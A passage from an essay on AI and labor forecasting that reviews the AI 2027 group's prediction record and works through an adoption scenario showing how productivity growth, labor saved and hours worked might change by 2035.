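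The group has erred in both directions. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75 percent. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes that another well-informed forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

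Productivity forecasters were too cautious in 1997 and too optimistic in 2006. Lifland and colleagues could be repeating either mistake, since a year of fast progress may be the start of a new trend or a temporary burst. But they give a date and a probability and say which policy would change the outcome, so readers will be able to score their forecast fairly.

### Which corrections would survive

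Suppose AI that can do nearly all office work arrives around 2028. By 2035 it can do 70 percent of all work, with most of the rest needing robots, and 90 percent of those uses are profitable. Each use saves 80 percent of the time. The result then depends mainly on adoption:

| Profitable uses adopted by 2035 | Labor saved | Added productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 2.3 |
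| 60% | 30% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 45% | 6.2 |

The distinction between feasibility and adoption would therefore matter even more than it does now. AI could shorten some of the lag between them by writing the software firms need at lower cost. It couldn't by itself change a law that requires a doctor to sign a report, or immediately replace a warehouse's equipment. Forecasts would also still need a date, a quantity and a wide range.

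The corrections that make forecasts of job loss less alarming would be much weaker. Past rates of occupational decline would be a poor guide, since no earlier machine could also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into. The scale effect would still raise output, but it would protect jobs only where people remained cheaper than machines, or where customers demanded or the law required human workers. Simon's argument from comparative advantage suggests that some work would always remain cheaper for people to do, but not that it would pay well.

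At the middle rate of adoption, productivity would grow about 5.2 percent a year, including the 1.5 percent annual growth of 2007–19. Output would have to grow just as fast to keep total hours from falling. If output grew only 2.6 percent a year, as it did in 2025, hours would fall by about 22 percent in ten years, much more than the Metaculus forecasters expect.

A forecaster who takes this scenario seriously should report it separately. Someone who gives it a one-in-three chance, and otherwise expects the 0.6 points from the worked example, gets an average of 1.6 points a year:

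(2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 3.7) = 1.6

This average is almost exactly Goldman Sachs's figure, yet the forecaster thinks growth will probably be far below or far above it. A government that planned for the average would prepare for too much disruption if growth turned out low and far too little if it turned out high.
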